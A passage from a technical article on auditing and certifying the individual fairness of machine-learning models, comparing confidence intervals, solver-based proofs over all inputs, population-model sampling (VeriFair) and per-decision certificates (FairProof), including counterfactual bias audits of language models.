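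The effect is probably small here because the distance comes from two logistic regressions with a few dozen coefficients each, and one person among 9,000 can barely change them. The effect is unlikely to explain the difference between 3.676 and 1.25. It matters more for results near the tolerance, such as those of the model that passed in one split and failed in nine.

Learning the distance from separate data would restore independence. The interval would then be valid for that distance, but the distance could still be wrong. In a simulation with two features, Maity and colleagues took the direction that the distance should ignore and rotated it by 5 and 10 degrees. The test then began to reject some models that were fair under the correct distance and relied heavily on the legitimate feature.

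They also bound how much an error in the distance can change the ratios. The bound guarantees a negligible effect only if the error shrinks faster than 1/n. An estimate from m records usually has an error of order 1/√m, so m would have to grow faster than n². For an audit of 9,000 people, n² is about 80 million records. The bound covers the worst case and may be far too pessimistic, but it cannot justify ignoring errors in a distance learned from a data set of ordinary size.

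### Large-sample intervals and Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid limit for every n and remains in use for fairness estimates, for example in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026). Its disadvantage is width. Suppose a COMPAS audit set has 1,600 people, which would give a normal interval about as wide as the one reported for the ordinary model. The two-sided 95% intervals would be:

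| Method | Audit value 0.06 | Audit value 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.048–0.072 | 0.013–0.027 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.049–0.073 | 0.014–0.028 |
| Hoeffding | 0.026–0.094 | 0–0.054 |

Both Hoeffding intervals contain the tolerance of 0.0365, so an auditor who relied on them could not decide either case. An auditor could decide both cases with either the normal or the exact interval. The exact interval is almost as narrow as the normal one and is valid at any sample size, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation for yes/no scores.

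Large-sample intervals can mislead when the sample is small. If the true audit value is 0.04, a sample of 50 contains nobody who counts toward it about 13% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and so is the normal upper limit. Bootstrapping does not help, because every resample from 50 zeros is also all zeros. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the value is below 0.0365, and would make this error well over the nominal 5% of the time. For the same sample, the exact one-sided limit is 0.058 and Hoeffding's is 0.173. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples.

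Hoeffding's inequality cannot replace the normal interval for loss ratios, because the ratios have no known maximum. A person whose loss rises from 0.001 to 1 has a ratio of 1,000. If such people are rare, most samples contain too few of them, and both the average and the standard deviation are too low. The true average then exceeds the upper limit more than 5% of the time, while the lower limit tends to be conservative. A finding of unfairness is therefore more reliable than a finding of fairness. An auditor who needs a dependable upper limit could instead measure the change in the predicted probability, since that change always lies between 0 and 1.

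### From an audit to a certificate

An audit tests the hypothesis that the model is fair. A small audit often finds too little evidence to reject this hypothesis, even if the model is unfair. Suppose the true audit value is 0.06 and the tolerance is 0.0365. With 100 people, an exact one-sided test at the 5% level rejects fairness only if at least eight of them count toward the audit value. The test fails to reject fairness for this unfair model about 75% of the time.

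A certificate puts the burden of proof on the model. The confidence interval leads to one of three conclusions:

- If the lower limit is above the tolerance, the data show that the model is unfair.
- If the upper limit is below the tolerance, the data support a certificate.
- If the tolerance lies between the limits, the audit is inconclusive.

In the COMPAS study, only the penalized logistic regression has an average upper limit below 0.0365. That average is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across repetitions, so some of the individual models may well have had upper limits above 0.0365. Part of this variation arises because each repetition trains a new model. A lender or a court would need the interval for the model it uses.

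The Adult results do not support a certificate for any model, because Maity and colleagues do not report upper limits. The figure of 1.021 for individual-fairness training is a lower limit. It varied by only 0.008 between splits, which suggests that the upper limit was also close to 1, but an auditor would have to calculate the upper limit.

The sample size needed for a certificate depends heavily on how the confidence limit is calculated. If the observed audit value is 0.02, the exact one-sided limit falls below 0.0365 with about 400 people, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 5,502. If no one in the sample counts toward the audit value, 81 people are enough for the exact limit.

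For group fairness, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has separate procedures for certifying groups as fair and for flagging unfair ones, both based on large-sample theory. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies how an auditor can decide whether a model meets a stated group fairness tolerance with as few queries as possible.

Even a valid upper limit may be too low, because the gradient search can miss the worst neighbor. Maity and colleagues point out that the test controls the false alarm rate for any number of search steps, but not the chance of missing an unfair model. They recommend running the search for as long as the computing budget allows.

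More steps do not always help. The earlier model that was fair only near its training data gives constant scores over large regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The search would leave nearly everyone in place and give a ratio of 1 with no sampling error, although at least 89.5% of the population has a violation of 1. The theorem of Maity and colleagues does not cover this model, which is not smooth enough, but the search could fail in the same way on a smooth model with nearly flat regions.

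The exhaustive search of Xue and colleagues avoids this problem, but their audit measures errors rather than changes in output. The penalized model misclassifies 34% of people, so even with an audit value of 0.02, up to 36% of predictions could depend on race or gender. To certify individual fairness in the sense used here, an auditor could count every changed prediction, whether or not the original was correct.

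### Audits of language models

A language model has no short list of features to compare, so auditors usually write pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. This tests a narrow form of individual fairness, in which the two people in each pair are at distance zero. Each pair often gets a yes-or-no score, in which case the exact binomial confidence limits apply.

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) draw 50 prompt sets at random from a distribution they specify, then use Clopper–Pearson limits to bound the probability that a model's responses to a new set are unbiased. *Lumos* (2025), a more general system for certifying language models, also offers these limits and includes counterfactual bias among its applications.

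The draws are independent because a computer generates them from a known distribution. The guarantee therefore holds at any sample size, but only for that distribution, which may be very different from what users write. Even if all 50 prompt sets receive unbiased responses, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is 92.9%, so up to 7.1% of prompt sets could still produce bias. The interval also does not account for scoring errors. In one experiment, the automatic bias detector agreed with human judgment in only 76% of cases.

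*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a larger test, with enough random pairs for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence. This takes at most 385 pairs by the usual large-sample formula and 738 by Hoeffding's inequality. The margin applies to the list of generated prompts that the pairs are drawn from.

Human scoring has similar problems. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports a bias rate of 26% on counterfactual questions, with a 95% interval of 20–31%. The rate differed significantly between graders, so a new panel might produce a different rate for the same responses.

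Randomness in the model's answers can also look like unfairness. If a model recommends an applicant 90% of the time regardless of gender, two independent answers will differ 18% of the time. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) address this in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* by sampling many answers to each version of a prompt and comparing the two distributions.

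Rewording alone can also change an answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. The binomial interval is about 13–17%, so sampling error cannot explain the changes. But paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of answers, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that for the gender swap.

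This weakens the evidence for gender bias, but it does not make the model individually fair. Two descriptions of the same patient should be at distance zero however they are worded, so changes caused by paraphrasing also violate individual fairness. Comparing with paraphrases helps identify the cause of the unequal treatment.

Yang and colleagues then repeated a study of medical triage with 100 patient descriptions, using paraphrases as the baseline. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of these involved gender. They caution that this does not prove there is no effect, partly because the sample was small. With 4,472 biographies, the same approach did detect gender bias in Qwen3-32B. Changing a biography to female made the model less likely to choose "professor" over "nurse", but the effect was usually too small to alter the answer. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage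 points more often than paraphrases did.

Some audits with paired prompts test only the average difference between groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives a language model the same resumes with different demographic markers and compares the groups' interview rates using McNemar's test, which checks whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 resumes, the model selects only the white version of 50 and only the Black version of another 50. The interview rates are equal and the test detects no difference, although the model treated 100 pairs unequally. An audit of individual fairness should count all 100, which gives a rate of 10% with an exact confidence interval of about 8–12%.

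## Certificates that do not depend on observed individuals

Certifiers can avoid relying on a sample of observed individuals by proving fairness for every possible input, generating people from a specified distribution, or certifying each person at the time of the decision. These methods avoid the sampling error of a data set, but each has its own drawbacks.

### Proofs over every possible input

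A local certificate fixes one person x and bounds how much the output can differ for anyone similar. A proof over every input lets both people vary:

maximize |f(x) − f(x′)| over all possible x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

An upper limit on this maximum also limits every individual's violation. This limit is not probabilistic, so the certifier needs no held-out data, and the certificate stays valid if the population changes.

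John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, treat two people as similar if each feature differs by at most its own threshold, which can be unlimited for protected attributes. For a linear score, the largest score difference between similar people is then easy to calculate. The earlier loan model, f = max(0, 0.6·income − 0.2·g + 0.3), is effectively linear because its score never falls below 0.1. Similar applicants can differ by up to 0.1 in income and 1 in g, so the largest score difference between any two similar applicants, observed or not, is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.26.

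Other models are much harder to certify. John and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree two. Their method for kernel classifiers is sound but incomplete. Any model it certifies as fair is fair, but the method may never reach an answer. To save time, it can let whole-number features such as age take fractional values. This adds records to the search and removes none, so a proof of fairness remains valid, but an apparent violation may involve a record that cannot exist.

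For a neural network, the solver works with two copies of the network, one for each person. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, write out the calculation as a mixed-integer program:

1. Give each copy its own inputs. Require the unprotected features to be equal, and let the protected ones differ.
2. For each neuron, write the weighted sum of its inputs as a − s, where a and s are at least zero and a is the neuron's output.
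3. Add a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and that forces either a or s to be zero. The output a is then the larger of zero and the weighted sum, as in a standard ReLU neuron.
4. Maximize the difference between the outputs of the two copies.

Replacing the equalities in step 1 with limits allows small differences in unprotected features. The 0/1 variables make the problem hard because a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and two copies have up to 4ⁿ. Solvers rule out many patterns at once, but their worst-case running time is still exponential.

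The solver has to analyze both copies together. Interval bounds on the whole input space would show only that loan scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the difference between two scores to 0.8. The solver also uses the constraint that the two incomes differ by at most 0.1, so it finds 0.26.

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) combines the two copies into one "product network" whose input is a pair of people, so that an existing verifier for single networks can do the search. Benussi and colleagues extend the approach to smooth activation functions by enclosing each curve between two piecewise-linear ones. Their solver lowers an upper bound on the maximum as the search proceeds, so a certifier can stop at any time and still have a valid certificate.

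### What solvers have proved

Benussi and colleagues certified networks with one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 units, allowing the solver three minutes for each. They also obtained nontrivial limits for networks with two layers of 2,048 units. The limits rose with network size, which they attributed mainly to the solver running out of time.

Their training method uses the solver to find the worst similar person for each training record. On Adult, it produced a network of 100 hidden units with a certified maximum of 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for sensitive subspace robustness. Training took nine hours. Getting a 95% limit this low from a sample with Chernoff's bound would require about 4,150 people, even if all their certificates were zero, and the limit would cover only the average violation.

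Networks trained in the ordinary way usually fail such tests. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) collected 25 networks of 10 to 318 neurons and checked whether changing only a protected attribute could change a decision. A standard solver decided only one case in 30 hours. Fairify's own tool divides the input space into parts and removes neurons that are always inactive within a part, leaving a smaller network to check. It decided 19 cases within 30 minutes and three more with a one-hour limit, and in all 22 the network was unfair. It did not certify any network over the whole input space.

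The tool's results for individual parts can still be useful. For a German Credit network with 24 neurons, the tool proved fairness in 199 of 201 parts and found violations in the other two. A certifier could use a sample and Clopper–Pearson limits to estimate the share of applicants in those two parts.

Khedr and Shoukry compared certificates around training records with certificates over all inputs. On Adult, with a similarity threshold of 0.03, they certified 100% of the regions around training records but only 66% of the input space. With a threshold of 0.07, the figures were 100% and 57%. The input-space figures are shares of the possible combinations of categorical features, many of which may describe nobody, and not shares of people. Results at different thresholds are also hard to compare, because they probably come from different networks. A larger threshold makes the requirement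 stricter, but the certified share of the input space rises from 6% at 0.05 to 66% at 0.10.

Training with a penalty on the product network raised the certified share on Adult from 6% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%. On a law school data set, the certified share rose only from 7% to 52%, and accuracy fell further, from 87.6% to 79.9%. Accuracy may fall partly because the penalty bounds the difference in score between any two people, similar or not, so only a model that gives everyone the same score can reduce the penalty to zero. Khedr and Shoukry therefore give the penalty a small weight and verify the finished network separately.

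Zhang and Sun start from a network that they can prove fair before training, because trained networks tend to be harder to verify. They report that, for every data set they used, the trained networks are also provably fair on all inputs.

The networks in these tests have not grown much. Akash and colleagues tested 20 networks in 2025, again with 10 to 318 neurons, and gave the solver 100 seconds at a time. Their method found violations in 18 of them. They describe the other two as certified, but they also report violations that Biswas and Rajan's tool found in both. Failing to find a violation proves fairness only if the solver has ruled out every possible pair.

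Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. A network with a few hundred neurons may be enough for a table with a dozen features, but language models have billions of parameters.

### People who do not exist

A model can fail a fairness proof over all possible inputs even if it treats every real person fairly. One violation that Biswas and Rajan found involves an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week and whose prediction changes with race. This person could exist, but the tool also checks people who could not. The Adult dataset records education both as a category and as a number, and the tool treats the two as independent, so they can contradict each other. Training a model to be fair to these impossible people can make it less accurate for real ones.

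The proof also covers rare people. A sample is likely to miss an 89-year-old applicant with a full-time job, for example, but individual fairness should protect this person as much as anyone else.

A certifier can exclude some impossible people by adding constraints, for example that the two education entries must agree. Biswas and Rajan also allow a developer to limit the proof to a chosen group, such as salespeople with at least a high school education who work more than 50 hours a week. But each constraint needs a better reason than that the people it excludes are absent from the data, or the proof will depend on the sample again.

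Their proofs depend slightly on the data, because the range of each feature comes from the training records. A new person from the same population falls outside the observed range of a numerical feature with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With Adult's 32,561 training records and five numerical features, at most 0.03% of new people would fall outside at least one range. A lender can remove this gap by referring their applications to a human reviewer.

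### Generating people from a population model

Approval rates and average violations depend on how common each kind of person is, so a proof over every input cannot establish them. A certifier can instead specify the distribution as a population model, a program that generates random people, and draw as large a sample as computing power allows.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes FairSquare, an early tool of this kind that uses a solver to check a decision program against a population model. FairSquare focused on group fairness and worked only for very small models. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) replaced the solver with random sampling. Their tool, VeriFair, only has to run the model, not analyze its internal structure.

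One of their examples is a hiring rule that makes an offer to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. In the population model, half the candidates are men. Men average 15 years of experience and women average 10, both with a standard deviation of 5, and college ranks average 25 with a standard deviation of 10. About 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women receive offers, a ratio of 0.86, which satisfies a requirement of at least 0.8. VeriFair would estimate both rates by generating candidates.

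### Sampling until the answer is clear

The number of people needed depends on how close the true ratio is to the requirement, and nobody knows the true ratio in advance. Hoeffding's inequality covers only a sample size fixed in advance, so its confidence interval is not guaranteed to be valid if we keep generating people until the interval lies entirely on one side of the requirement.

Dividing β equally among the checks is impossible here because their number has no limit. Hoeffding's margin is a fixed multiple of 1/√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of a running average eventually exceeds any such multiple, unless all the scores are equal. If sampling continued forever, Hoeffding's interval would therefore miss the true value at some point with probability 1.

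VeriFair uses an adaptive concentration inequality, which remains valid whenever the certifier decides to stop. Its margin is

τ(n) = √((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/β)) / n).

The term log₁.₁ n counts how many times the sample has grown by 10%. It is inside another logarithm, so the margin shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. For β = 0.05, the margin is 0.078 at n = 1,000, compared with 0.043 for Hoeffding's inequality. At n = 1,000,000, the margins are 0.0025 and 0.0014.

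Bastani and colleagues tested VeriFair on a neural network that recognizes sketches of dogs. A second network, the population model, generated sketches like those that people draw in the United States and elsewhere. Together, the networks have about 16 million parameters. The classifier was required to recognize dogs in sketches from other countries at least 85% as often as in American ones.

VeriFair judged the classifier unfair, with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, since the true ratio is about 59%. The paper's introduction gives the running time as 697 seconds, while the results section gives 606 seconds and 28,000 samples. Raising the failure probability to 10⁻⁵ halved the time. The gap between the true ratio and the required ratio had a far larger effect. With a requirement of 60%, VeriFair took 84 hours to decide, and with 59% it had not finished after 96 hours.

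All the requirements in these experiments compare groups. For individual fairness, Bastani and colleagues suggest generating random pairs of people and estimating how often the difference in a pair's outputs exceeds the distance between the two people. As with matched pairs from a sample, the estimate reveals little if similar pairs are rare. A certifier could instead compute a local certificate for each generated person and average the results, because the adaptive inequality covers any scores between 0 and 1. With a million people, β = 0.05 and a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's one-sided margin would be 0.0012.

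### Errors in the population model

The failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ applies only to the generated population, not the real one. Suppose women in the hiring example have 8 years of experience on average instead of 10. Then 73.2% of them receive offers, the ratio falls to 0.75, and the rule fails the requirement. Generating more candidates from the wrong model would lower the failure probability but would not correct the answer.

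A bound on the total variation distance between the two populations would also bound the resulting error, but justifying that bound requires information about real people. Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting the population model to data. The fitted model then has sampling error, which VeriFair's interval does not include.

When no population model is available, they also suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive. The adaptive inequality allows this if the applicants are independent draws from a stable population. However, an unfair model could make many decisions before VeriFair detects the problem.

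Certificates for language models avoid the mismatch when the claim concerns only the generated prompts. To certify counterfactual bias, Chaudhary and colleagues add random prefixes to prompts that differ in the demographic group they mention. Some prefixes are random tokens, and others come from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The certificates use 50 random prompt sets and Clopper–Pearson limits.

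Generating more prompts makes the certificate more precise, up to the limit set by the budget. If every set of prompts produces unbiased responses, going from 50 sets to 368 raises the lower end of the 95% interval from 92.9% to 99%.

### A certificate with each decision

A lender can also wait until someone applies and then certify the model's treatment of that person. *FairProof* (2024) does this while keeping the model secret. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model's weights. Each customer then receives a local certificate and a zero-knowledge proof that the lender computed it correctly for the committed model. The commitment prevents the lender from using a fairer model for the certificates than for the decisions.

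This approach has no sampling error because everyone who receives a decision also receives a certificate. It needs no claim about a population, and it covers rare applicants and people from a new state as well as anyone else. The average of the certified limits over all past applicants is an upper limit on their average violation. Using that average to predict how future applicants will be treated brings back sampling error, because the past applicants are then a sample.

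The main disadvantage is that the certificates give no assurance before deployment. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model does not know how many customers will get poor certificates, and customers find out whether theirs is poor only when they apply. The lender also has to compute a certificate and a proof for every decision.

A lender could promise to use the model only when the certificate is at most, say, 0.1, and to send all other applications to a loan officer. Every automated decision would then have a violation of at most 0.1. But the model could decide one application while the loan officer decides a similar one, and the lender would need a sample or a population model to estimate beforehand how many applications the loan officer would handle.

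### How the approaches compare

The table leaves out errors in the fair distance, which affect all four approaches.

| Basis of the certificate | What it guarantees | For whom | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution | With a margin for sampling error, a limit on the average violation at a stated confidence | The population the sample came from, and nearby populations if γ allows for change | Sampling error and loose local certificates |
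| Every possible input | A limit on the largest violation | Everyone within the permitted ranges, including people who do not exist | A loose limit if the solver stops early |
| Specified distribution | A limit on a rate or an average at a stated confidence | The generated population | The difference between the generated and real populations, plus a sampling error that more computing can reduce |
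| Each decision | A limit on one person's violation | The person who receives the certificate | A loose local certificate, and no information about future applicants |
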